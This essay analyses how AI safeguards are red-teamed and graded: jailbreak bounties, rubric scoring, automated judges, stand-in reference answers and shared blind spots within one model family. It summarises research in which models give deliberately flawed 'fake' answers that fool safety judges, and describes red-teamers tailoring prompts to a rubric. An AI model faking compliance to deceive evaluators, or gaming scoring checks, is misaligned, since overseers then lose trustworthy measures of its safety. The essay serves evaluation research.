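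The 14% success rate in the bounty sample doesn't contradict the automated test, where 86% of attacks succeeded against the refusal-trained model, because the automated test left out prompts that had failed on a helpful-only model. If we apply the same filter to the bounty sample, and assume that every prompt that worked on the refusal-trained model also worked on the helpful-only one, the success rate against the refusal-trained model becomes 14/16, or about 88%. The close match is partly luck, since the two tests used different questions and pass marks.

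It is also fairer to compare the 0.5% success rate against the full system with the baseline of about 16%. About 84% of the prompts would have failed against a model with no safeguards, so the safeguards account for only part of the 99.5% failure rate. Reducing the success rate from 16% to 0.5% is still a very good result.

### What happens when red-teamers have seen a rubric?

It helps to let red-teamers practise on old questions with the rubrics attached, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their last two systems. A red-teamer who has seen a rubric knows roughly how detailed an answer has to be and wastes less time on vague ones. Sample questions also make the subject clearer. In the first bounty, nine of the 113 reports described attacks on the wrong subject.

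The practice material also shows red-teamers how to score points. A red-teamer who studies the sourdough rubric learns that every temperature, time and quantity earns a separate point. She can't copy the phrases for a live question, but she can develop prompts that make the model produce many numbers, whether or not those numbers are useful.

Disclosing the rubric to red-teamers makes for a demanding test of the safeguards, since a real misuser never sees one. It also makes the score a less trustworthy measure of danger, because some of any improvement may come from tailoring attempts to the rubric. The questions and payments changed too, so the published results can't show the effect of disclosure alone. A developer could check by having specialists grade answers from before and after the change without knowing which were which. If the rubric scores had risen and the specialists' grades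 had not, the red-teamers would have learned to satisfy the rubric without getting more dangerous information.

### How much is half an answer worth?

Whether the bounty's pass mark is too strict or too lenient depends on how much half an answer would help an attacker. In the full version of their illustrative uplift model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with half the detail and 5% of the time with less.

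With a helpful-only model, the attacker always gets full detail. With the guarded system, they get it at 60% of the steps and half the detail at the other 40%, so their average chance of completing a step is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The difference between 0.95 and 0.77 looks modest, but it compounds. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from $0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7%, to $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million. The reduction is

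$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000$$

The paper reports a median reduction of 100,000-fold, which need not match the figure calculated from averages. In a typical run, the attacker gets half the detail at 20 of the 50 steps, and each of those steps divides their chance of success by 1.9, for a total reduction of $1.9^{20}$, or about 376,000-fold. The calculation from averages gives a smaller reduction because a few lucky runs with fewer such steps raise the average chance of success. The paper's figure is a round power of ten and lies between these two results.

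All of these numbers depend heavily on the 50% for half an answer, which is an assumption. The table shows how they change when only that figure varies.

| Chance of completing a step with half the detail | Chance of finishing all 50 steps | Reduction compared with a helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 4 in 10 billion | 170 million-fold |
| 50% (the paper's assumption) | About 2 in a million | 36,000-fold |
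| 80% | 0.29% | 26-fold |
| 90% | 2.7% | 3-fold |

The reduction also depends on the number of steps, and under the paper's assumptions it is only 8-fold over ten steps. The calculation allows one try at each step, though Sharma and colleagues note that real people could recover from some mistakes by asking again. If the attacker could try every step twice, with independent results, the 36,000-fold reduction over 50 steps would shrink to about 190-fold.

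The uplift model also fits poorly with the bounty's pass mark. A jailbreak that answered every question at half the detail would count as universal and could earn the top prize. Under the model, someone using it would finish a 50-step project with a probability of $0.5^{50}$, less than one in a hundred trillion. Either the pass mark is extremely cautious or half an answer helps more than the model implies. Caution is a good reason to set a low pass mark, but if that is the reason, the developer can't use the 50% mark as evidence that half-detailed leaks are harmless.

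Which half of the information the attacker gets probably matters most. A sourdough recipe that leaves out the steam produces a loaf with a dull crust, while one that leaves out the starter produces a dense loaf that doesn't rise. Either omission loses one point on the rubric. For a harmless subject like this, a developer could measure the effect directly by giving people recipes with different topics missing and counting the good loaves.

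### Grading without a reference answer

StrongREJECT, a grader built by Souly and colleagues, needs no reference answer. In 2024, many papers claimed success rates near 100% for new jailbreaks, often because they counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one jailbreak's claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

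StrongREJECT gives a language model the forbidden question and the answer. The model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. The story about the baker might get a 1 for being specific and a 2 for being convincing. These rescale to 0 and 0.25, which average to a score of about 0.13. A full sourdough recipe might get two 5s and score 1.

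This method has two advantages over a rubric. A good recipe isn't marked down for using a different technique from the stand-in's, and the developer doesn't have to keep a file of dangerous reference answers. But the grader needs enough subject knowledge to tell a complete answer from a merely plausible one. If it doesn't detect that the yeast recipe isn't for sourdough, it could easily give a high score. It also rates how convincing an answer is, and a false answer can be convincing.

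The grader's instructions also favor high scores. In the version that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, the grader must choose the higher score when it can't decide between two. That makes sense for a safety test, where missing a leak is worse than raising a false alarm, but a bounty program that used the same rule would overpay for some jailbreaks.

To check StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five labellers to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's scores differed from these medians by 0.077 on average. The scores from a method that only searched for refusal phrases differed by 0.580.

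Most of those answers were easy to grade, however. The published averages imply that the labellers rated about three-quarters of them completely harmless. On the others, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.196, or most of a step on the five-point scale. Souly and colleagues had also chosen questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so labellers could easily check the answers. Answers to advanced questions about weapons are much harder to check.

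### Do newer graders agree with people?

The best recent graders match human labels fairly often. Mu tested the six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. Five of the graders need a general language model as the judge, and Mu gave them all the same uncensored version of Qwen, an open model, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. On the first set, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, ahead of StrongREJECT at 89.5%. JADES also came first on the second set, which is some reassurance because its developers had created the first set and might have built their idea of success into it.

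Agreement can be high just because most of the answers are failures, though. The second set had 330 answers, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. A grader that called every answer a failure would have agreed with them 78% of the time. One of the graders, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, agreed with them 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful had been labelled that way by people.

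Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a more extreme case, in which eight language models graded the same 900 answers with the same instructions, and the share they marked as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 answers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B marked none as complying. It still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of them, because most were refusals. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate might have used this grader and declared a vulnerable model safe.

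The small graders mostly put harmful answers in a category for evasive ones. Bin Safi's instructions listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion, and some jailbreaks make the model answer in those forms. If a story about a baker contained a recipe, a grader that reacted to the story and ignored the recipe would label the answer evasive. Without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate in those two sets was only 2 to 3 times the lowest. So the choice of grader matters a great deal, but even a high grade from a strong model doesn't establish that dangerous information got out.

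Studies also disagree about whether graders overcount or undercount harmful answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a test that produced four million answers, 500 of which were labelled by hand. The paper estimates that only 14% of the successes reported by a grader called Granite were harmful, compared with 79% for the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. But the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two had flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

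In two other studies, people found more successes than the automated graders did. Human annotators labelled samples of Bin Safi's two sets and judged 27.1% and 28.2% of the answers compliant, after adjusting for how the samples were drawn. The reference grader rated 16.5% and 14.9% of the same answers compliant. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator reviewed 618 answers, mostly ones on which the automated grader had been uncertain, and counted 494 successful attacks. Only 69% of those had been labelled successful automatically. Both comparisons have weaknesses, since Bin Safi's samples were small and the other study relied on one person and unusually hard cases.

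False alarms become a bigger problem as safeguards improve, because a smaller share of the reported successes are real. JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed attacks in Mu's second set as successes, the lowest rate of the six graders. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attacks and 50 of them succeed. At that error rate, the grader would report about 390 false successes, so even if it caught all 50 real ones, only about one in nine reported successes would be real. The developer might then conclude that its safeguards fail much more often than they do. Reading the 440 reported successes by hand is manageable and would remove most of these errors. Finding successes that the grader missed would mean searching through the other 9,560 answers.

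Human labels are also imperfect. For *Speak Easy* (2025), 27 graduate students judged whether 360 answers were harmful, with three students labelling each answer. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study used these labels to test HarmScore, a grader that rates how informative an answer is and how easily someone could act on it. HarmScore matched the students' labels about as well as a grader based on GPT-4o. It did best in categories where people wanted instructions, including chemistry, and worse on requests such as writing a misleading article, where the answer contains no instructions to follow.

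Rating whether someone could act on an answer comes closer to measuring uplift than counting topics. But a graduate student can only judge whether instructions look usable, which in specialist subjects may be very different from whether they work. As far as these studies describe them, the human judges were labellers, students and the researchers themselves, not weapons specialists. Sharma and colleagues checked some of their grader's results by hand but report no rate of agreement with specialists, so it is unclear how often a passing grade in the bounty meant a dangerous answer.

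## What if the reference answer is wrong or incomplete?

Even a grader that compares answers perfectly could give wrong grades, because it only checks them against what a helpful-only model wrote, which may be wrong. In their prompts, Sharma and colleagues call such a reference answer a "gold-standard" and tell the grader that the rubric comes from "high-quality completions". They describe no step in which a specialist checks the facts. The main protection against a false statement is that it normally has to appear in most of the five reference answers before it enters the rubric.

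### What five matching answers show

That protection works well against occasional slips and badly against habits. Suppose a helpful-only model gives the same wrong oven temperature for sourdough with probability $p$ each time someone asks. The chance that the mistake appears in at least three of five answers is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| How often the model makes the mistake | Chance that most of the five answers contain it |
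|---|---|
| 20% of answers | 6% |
| 40% of answers | 32% |
| 60% of answers | 68% |
| 80% of answers | 94% |

If the model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, taking more samples makes that mistake more likely to enter the rubric. For example, if the mistake appears in 60% of the model's answers, and the developer takes 25 answers and keeps whatever most of them contain, the mistake enters the rubric 85% of the time. Agreement among the answers shows what this one model tends to say, but the developer wants several independent opinions.

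*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these habits self-consistent errors. It found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary from one sample to the next, while self-consistent errors stay as common or become more common. All four types of error-detection method it tested had serious trouble with self-consistent errors. A developer that switched to a larger stand-in would therefore probably get fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them would get through a majority filter.

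*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines why a model's samples agree on wrong answers. For the open-weight models it covers, the agreement was "essentially mechanical". A model's lean towards one wrong answer is enough to produce a consensus, because the model keeps repeating that answer.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss answer each multiple-choice question about practical biology many times and took the most popular choice. Adding more answers to the vote did not raise the score. This is some evidence that most of the wrong answers were not slips, because voting should have corrected many slips.

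### How a mistake becomes a point

In the sourdough example, the rubric has 12 topics and the bounty requires 4. Suppose the oven should be at about 240 °C, but the stand-in has learned 150 °C and gives that figure in four of its five answers. The merging model follows its instructions, keeps 150 °C and drops the one correct figure.

Two red-teamers now submit recipes that differ only in the oven temperature:

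| Topic in the rubric | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of water | Point | Point |
| Proportion of salt | Point | Point |
| Length of the first rise | Point | Point |
| Oven temperature: 150 °C | Gives 240 °C, no point | Gives 150 °C, point |
| Total | 3, fails | 4, passes |

The developer rejects the recipe with the right temperature and pays for the one that makes a pale, doughy loaf.

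The grader might have learned enough about baking to detect the problem, but its job is to apply the rubric. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that follows its instructions and relies on the reference it receives, so an ideal judge would reproduce the reference's mistake. A lenient grader could credit the first recipe, since Sharma and colleagues let their grader accept closely related concepts that play the same role, and 240 °C is also an oven temperature, but the second recipe would still get its point.

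One wrong topic changes the result only for an answer close to the pass mark. A correct recipe that would otherwise earn 8 points still passes easily with 7. Several wrong topics do more damage because the pass mark stays the same. The reference answers earn points for their own mistakes, so their average stays at 8. If 3 of the 12 topics were wrong, a perfect recipe could earn at most 9 points. A strong pass takes 6 points, so the recipe would need two-thirds of the points it could earn, instead of half with a correct rubric.

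Factual mistakes do much less harm in classifier training, because the classifier has to recognise attempts to give forbidden information. A developer that forbids sourdough recipes also wants to block one with the wrong oven temperature, so the label "forbidden" is still right and the recipe is still a good training example.

### What the stand-in leaves out

Incomplete reference answers may be a more common problem than wrong ones. In one experiment in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader marked 624 answers to factual questions as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. It wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The study also examined 26 answers that human annotators judged right but that had been labeled wrong based on the references. Graders with only the references gave these answers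 average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while graders with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

The study concludes that a grader can trust a match with a reference but needs independent facts when the references don't settle whether an answer is correct. Trusting a match assumes that the references are correct. The study took its references from an existing question-answering dataset, and there is less reason to trust a stand-in's answers.

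*Do Before You Judge* (2025) comes closer to the stand-in's situation. The judging model first answers the question itself, then uses its answer as the reference. Its judgments improved on questions it had answered correctly but got worse on those it had answered wrongly, where it could penalise correct answers for disagreeing with its own. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) carries the same risk in jailbreak research, because it uses references written by GPT-3.5-turbo to help decide whether answers from newer models such as GPT-4o-mini are "incorrect".

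An answer can also lose points for using a different method. The sourdough rubric describes a white loaf, but a baker can make an excellent sourdough from rye. Rye dough is wet and sticky, so she spoons it into a tin instead of folding and shaping it. She uses more water and different rising times, and can skip the overnight rise and the steam. A complete rye recipe might match only five topics: feeding the starter, checking that it is ready, the salt, the dough temperature and the oven temperature. That would pass the bounty but would not be a strong pass. If the recipe were written for readers who already had an active starter, it would score 3 and fail.

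The rubric could list rye flour as an alternative to white. However, Sharma and colleagues tell the merging model to focus on the recommended or most common option and to include others only if they appear consistently in the answers. A method that the stand-in can describe but rarely does therefore tends to be missing from the rubric, along with the methods it can't describe.

A typical reference answer covers about two-thirds of the merged rubric, and the developer can use this coverage as a rough warning. If the answers cover 90% of one rubric and 60% of another, the second question probably has more than one good answer, or the model is unsure of it. But high coverage doesn't mean the rubric is correct. When the stand-in confidently repeats 150 °C in all five answers, the mistake raises average coverage just as a true statement would.

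Open questions can also produce very short rubrics. Suppose the question is how to make bread taste more sour. Each of the five answers suggests a different mixture of methods, and only five topics appear in three or more answers. If the average answer covers two-thirds of those topics, the average score is about 3.3, and the bounty requires just 2 topics. A short answer that names two common methods would pass, while a specialist's answer with six unusual methods would score zero.

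A rubric can also become outdated, because developers replace their guarded models, as Anthropic did between the campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues report. If a developer kept a rubric written by an older stand-in, a newer guarded model would get no credit for what it had learned since. Its answers would usually still pass, because they would include most of the older material. The bigger problem is that an answer far more useful than the references could get the same grade as one that only matched them. A stronger model might even lose points for leaving out an unnecessary step. The developer can avoid much of this by generating new reference answers whenever it changes the guarded model, which should cost little compared with a red-teaming campaign.

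The stand-in's knowledge also limits the classifier. If the stand-in was not trained on text about rye sourdough, it can't write a rye recipe for the classifier's training data. The classifier may still block one, because rye and white recipes share much of their vocabulary and the classifier is a language model with knowledge of its own. It is harder to say whether it would block an unfamiliar chemical or biological method, and an automated test with only ten questions offers little evidence.

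### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A model can also give a false answer deliberately. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., September 2025) reported that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate flaws. In one example, a model described how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

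Their first experiment tested which kind of response models prefer. They gave more than 80 models requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful questions, and told each model to choose whether to sacrifice honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The instructions included an example of each, and the model reasoned in writing before it chose.

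Many models faked, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more often. Models from the same company could differ sharply. For example, Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not. Among the 41 models in one comparison, the correlation between faking and general capability was weak (0.21) and not statistically significant.

Panfilov and colleagues looked for a cause of the faking and didn't find one. Models faked about as often after a later stage of preference training as before it. Letting models reason before answering made no significant difference. The models that faked most also didn't tend to lie more on a separate honesty test.

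The second experiment measured how convincing the fakes were. This time the instructions told the models to write answers that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight automated judges, including StrongREJECT and HarmScore. The judges scored fakes from more capable models as harmful more often, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled all eight judges. Llama Guard did best, but Panfilov and colleagues attributed this to its tendency to miss harmful answers in general.

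This doesn't show how often models fake answers in ordinary use. In the first experiment, the models chose from a list that included faking, and in the second they were following instructions. The paper also cites anecdotal reports of unprompted faking, including red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model seemed to go along with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer.

The judges read only the text, so Panfilov and colleagues looked inside the models with a probe to detect the deception. They trained the probe on examples of a model stating facts honestly and dishonestly. They then needed problems where they could prove an answer was wrong, so they rewrote school mathematics problems around harmful topics. If a model could solve a problem in harmless wording but got the harmful version wrong after being told to deceive, they counted the wrong answer as deliberate.

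They compared the probe with GPT-5, which read each model's written reasoning as well as its answer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a detector misses deceptive answers or wrongly flags honest ones.

| Model under test | Probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
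| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |

Both methods worked fairly well on the larger models and failed on the smallest. GPT-5 probably did well because the models often wrote down their intention to deceive. Panfilov and colleagues found that the probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers that the three 32-billion-parameter models gave to the ClearHarm questions, and less than 5% of those models' answers to ordinary requests.

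The probe's result shows that the models were trying to deceive, but not that their answers were harmless, because nobody tested whether the fake instructions would work. A model may accidentally give working instructions while trying to give fake ones. The probe also gave no useful signal for models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing.

### What if the stand-in fakes its answers?

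A helpful-only model has less reason to fake answers, since developers train it to comply. But some safety training can remain, and the cause of faking is unknown, so developers can't assume that removing refusals also removes faking. The training could even encourage it. If an automated judge rewards compliance and accepts convincing fakes, the model gets the same reward for a fake as for a real answer. Wallace and colleagues trained a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by rewarding compliance with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. The model's later biology results suggest that this training didn't lead to faking on a large scale, but a few fakes among many good answers would be hard to notice.

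A refusal filter wouldn't catch a fake answer, because a fake looks like compliance, but the majority filter might. If the stand-in invented a different false ingredient in each of its five answers, none of them would enter the rubric, leaving a shorter rubric of whatever the fakes had in common, probably the safe and general parts. If the stand-in spoiled the recipe in the same way each time, the flaw would become a point in the rubric. In both cases, a jailbreak that extracted the real recipe could score too low, and the developer would overestimate its safeguards.

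A fake answer might also come from the guarded model, and a good reference answer should help catch it. None of the eight judges in the study used a rubric drawn from an unguarded model's answers, so their failure doesn't show that such a rubric would fail too. A fake with invented temperatures and times would match few of the topics in a correct rubric. A subtler fake would be harder to catch. It might copy the whole sourdough recipe but tell the baker to pour boiling water over the starter first. The recipe would still match all 12 topics, even though the water would kill the yeast.

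A developer can check its own stand-in more easily than the researchers could, because it has the weights, which let it run a probe, and can read the model's reasoning. It could also give the stand-in the disguised mathematics problems. If the stand-in solved them in harmless wording but failed them in harmful wording, its reference answers on weapons would deserve little trust.

### Would a knowledge-injected model do better?

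If the stand-in is limited by what it knows, one remedy is to add more knowledge. A search found no published classifiers or grading pipelines that use a knowledge-injected model, so this use is still only a proposal. The available evidence comes from two August 2025 studies designed to answer other questions.

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become after its release, when anyone could retrain it. They removed its refusals, then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser. The resulting model answered long written questions about biology very well, and on one such test it scored above the approximate expert baseline. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of the added training data targeted that skill. It also scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's own biology tests. According to OpenAI's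 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this retrained model did not reach "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, which suggests that a helpful-only model with a search tool may provide much of what a knowledge-injected model would, at far lower cost. But Wallace and colleagues mainly trained by rewarding good answers, and they point out that further training on large amounts of text, such as the hazardous documents the company had filtered out, might add more knowledge.

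The results are less encouraging about accuracy. The long-answer test used detailed rubrics and an automated grader, so a high score showed that the answers covered the expected points, but not that every statement was right or that the instructions would work. The weakness at finding mistakes is a concern because a model that can't spot a wrong step in someone else's procedure may well write one into its own. A knowledge-injected stand-in could therefore produce fuller reference answers that still contained errors.

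In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them first removed text about biology that could contribute to weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that subject, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. They remained weak on the subject even after the researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text.

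A modest amount of further training may therefore not fill a gap left by the original training. The added text came to about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens each model was first trained on. A large helpful-only model that already knows the subject well might learn much faster. But several developers now filter hazardous material out of their training data, and a helpful-only model made from a filtered model would have the same gaps.

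Retrieval worked much better. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers also suggest that a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a database and give its models access only when they serve trusted users. A similar database would suit a stand-in, since the developer could disconnect the database after writing the reference answers.

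None of this tested long answers, though. The questions were multiple-choice or asked the model to rate short possible answers, and the passages in the retrieval test made the right choice obvious even to a non-expert. To write a reference answer, a stand-in would have to combine several documents, notice where they disagreed and fill in whatever they left out. Small errors also add up. If a model got each of the 12 details in a sourdough recipe right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 12 would be right only

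$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

of the time.

Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original version of one test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore used versions that were harder to game. Even so, when they trained models on deliberately false biology, the filtered models' scores often went up. They suspect that the false text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. A developer that used such a test to check a knowledge-injected model could mistake such an improvement for expertise.

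If a red-teamer pastes a specialist paper into her prompt, the guarded model may give details that a stand-in without the paper would have missed, and those details won't earn credit under the rubric. It seems sensible to give the stand-in the same search tools as the guarded model, so that the references reflect what the deployed product can do. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could probably have found it with the same tool, so the model may contribute little.

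A better-informed stand-in would also raise the pass mark, which is a fraction of the average reference score. Suppose a knowledge-injected model produces a sourdough rubric with 24 topics, and its own answers cover 16 on average. The bounty would then require half of that, or 8. If the ordinary helpful-only model still covers only 8 topics, a jailbreak would have to extract everything the guarded model would normally provide just to pass. Fewer jailbreaks would succeed, so the classifiers would look better without having changed. To avoid this, the developer could take the topics from the knowledge-injected model but base the pass mark on the ordinary helpful-only model's average. The bounty would again require 4 topics, and a red-teamer who extracted the rye recipe could get credit for it.

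## Is it circular for one model family to supply the data, the standard and the judge?

The arrangement is partly circular. In Anthropic's two papers, every model named as writing the reference answers or grading the attacks is a version of Claude. Dangerous information that Claude models lack could therefore be missing from the training data, the rubrics and the tests all at once. Using other companies' models for either job would make the stand-in's gaps matter less, because those models might have information it lacks. A new way of asking for familiar content is less likely to be missed, because people wrote the attacks in the bounties.

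### Who does what

The table shows what Sharma and colleagues disclose about the first bounty and the automated test, and what Cunningham and colleagues disclose about the four later systems.

| Job | First bounty | Automated test | Four later systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the training data | Helpful-only model, not named | Helpful-only model, not named | Not named, but the data follow the 2025 method |
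| Supplying the test attacks | People, whose applications Claude 3 Opus scored | Anthropic's combinations of jailbreak techniques, filtered with a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
| Writing the reference answers | Helpful-only models, not named | Helpful-only models, not named | "Models without safeguards", not named |
| Grading | Claude, version not given | Language models, not named | Language models, not named |
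| Serving as the classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, smaller internal models and a probe |
| Being guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 |

The unnamed models needn't be Claude models, though it would be odd for Anthropic to have another company's model write its weapons answers.

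The most important model the papers leave unnamed is the one that wrote the training data for the later systems. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts in one early training set. Anthropic may have still used a model from that generation, which would presumably know less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model the later systems guarded. Or it may have used a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 itself, which would know much the same things as the guarded model.

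Four things could go wrong when one family does so many jobs:

- Anthropic uses the constitution to decide both what the classifier blocks and what earns points, so a mistake in it affects both.
- The models that write the data, write the reference answers and grade the attacks may all lack the same knowledge.
- A stand-in decides which attacks enter the automated test.
- Anthropic measures an attack's success only against its own unguarded models.

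### One constitution for blocking and grading

The prompt that Sharma and colleagues use to write rubrics repeats the forbidden half of the chemical-weapons constitution almost word for word. It cuts the permitted half to two entries, on laboratory safety and elementary chemistry. The classifier and the rubric therefore use the same definition of danger. This makes some sense, since a chemical-weapons classifier shouldn't score lower for letting a phishing email through.

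The circularity becomes a problem if the constitution is wrong. Suppose the developer lists keeping a sourdough starter alive as a permitted topic because it looks like a harmless hobby. The stand-in writes harmless examples about starters, and the classifier learns to let them through. The model that writes the rubric leaves starters out because they are on the permitted list. Anyone can now get the hardest part of the sourdough recipe by asking for it, and attacks on the system won't reveal the mistake because the rubric gives no points for that answer.

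The prompt offers some protection against this because it allows permitted material into the rubric if it is essential to the answer, so a careful model might keep the starter. Sharma and colleagues also credit three of the paper's authors with expertise in the areas of harm, so the developers did not rely on a model alone to decide what is dangerous. Human experts who wrote the training data and graded the attacks from the same faulty list would make the same mistake, so the problem doesn't come from using a stand-in.

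The choice of questions narrows the test further. Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers only "non-infohazardous" questions, which reveal nothing dangerous by themselves. Anthropic had little choice, since it was showing the questions to hundreds of outsiders. But this requirement presumably rules out any question that names an obscure and effective method, and a stand-in is least likely to know obscure methods.

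### Gaps that the classifier and the test share

An invented example shows how much a shared gap could matter. Suppose 10% of the dangerous answers a guarded model could give depend on knowledge the stand-in lacks. The classifier's training data included nothing like them, so it misses 90% of them, but only 5% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 dangerous answers, 100 are unfamiliar and 90 of those get through. Of the 900 familiar ones, 45 get through. The true miss rate is

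$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.135$$

or 13.5%. If the developer builds its test with the same stand-in, the test contains only familiar content, so it reports a miss rate of 5%. Two-thirds of the answers that get through are of a kind that the test leaves out.

If a share $u$ of the dangerous content is unfamiliar to the stand-in, and the classifier misses a share $a$ of the unfamiliar content and $b$ of the familiar, the test understates the miss rate by $u(a-b)$. The gap is small if the stand-in's training covers nearly all the dangerous content, or if the classifier catches unfamiliar content almost as well as familiar content.

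| Share of content that is unfamiliar | Misses on unfamiliar content | Misses on familiar content | True miss rate | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 5.85% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% | 1% |

The last row is the most worrying for a developer that keeps improving its classifier, because the test becomes more misleading as the classifier gets better at familiar content. The reported miss rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, while the true rate has fallen by only about a quarter.

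Nobody has published real values for $u$ or $a$. The 10% may be too high when the stand-in is a helpful-only copy of the guarded model, because content that neither model knows can't leak unless a user or a search tool supplies it. The 10% is more plausible when the stand-in is several generations older. The 90% may also be too high, for the same reasons that a classifier might block a rye recipe without having seen one in training.

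### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Using another company's model would help only if it made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It uses existing results from two public leaderboards, which together cover several hundred models.

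On the first leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On the second, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

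Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for differences in accuracy. Sharing a basic architecture added another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions. Two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures still agreed about 40% of the time, roughly three times the chance rate. The most accurate models also had the most similar errors. A developer that replaced its grader with a competitor's best model would probably remove only a small part of the overlap in errors.

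These figures may overstate how much models share blind spots, because they compare the models' agreement with random choice, and some wrong options are tempting to everyone, including people. If a question's official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one will also count as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers, much as a developer grades a jailbreak against a stand-in's. They used each company's most accurate model on Helm as a judge and treated its answers as correct. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company, because they earned credit for repeating its mistakes. It also underrated models more accurate than the judge.

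In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them even when the judges have no answer key. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. Nine judge models then marked the written answers right or wrong from their own knowledge.

The multiple-choice results showed how accurate each model was and how closely its answers resembled the judge's. To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

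$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two models would agree 70% of the time by chance but agree 85% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

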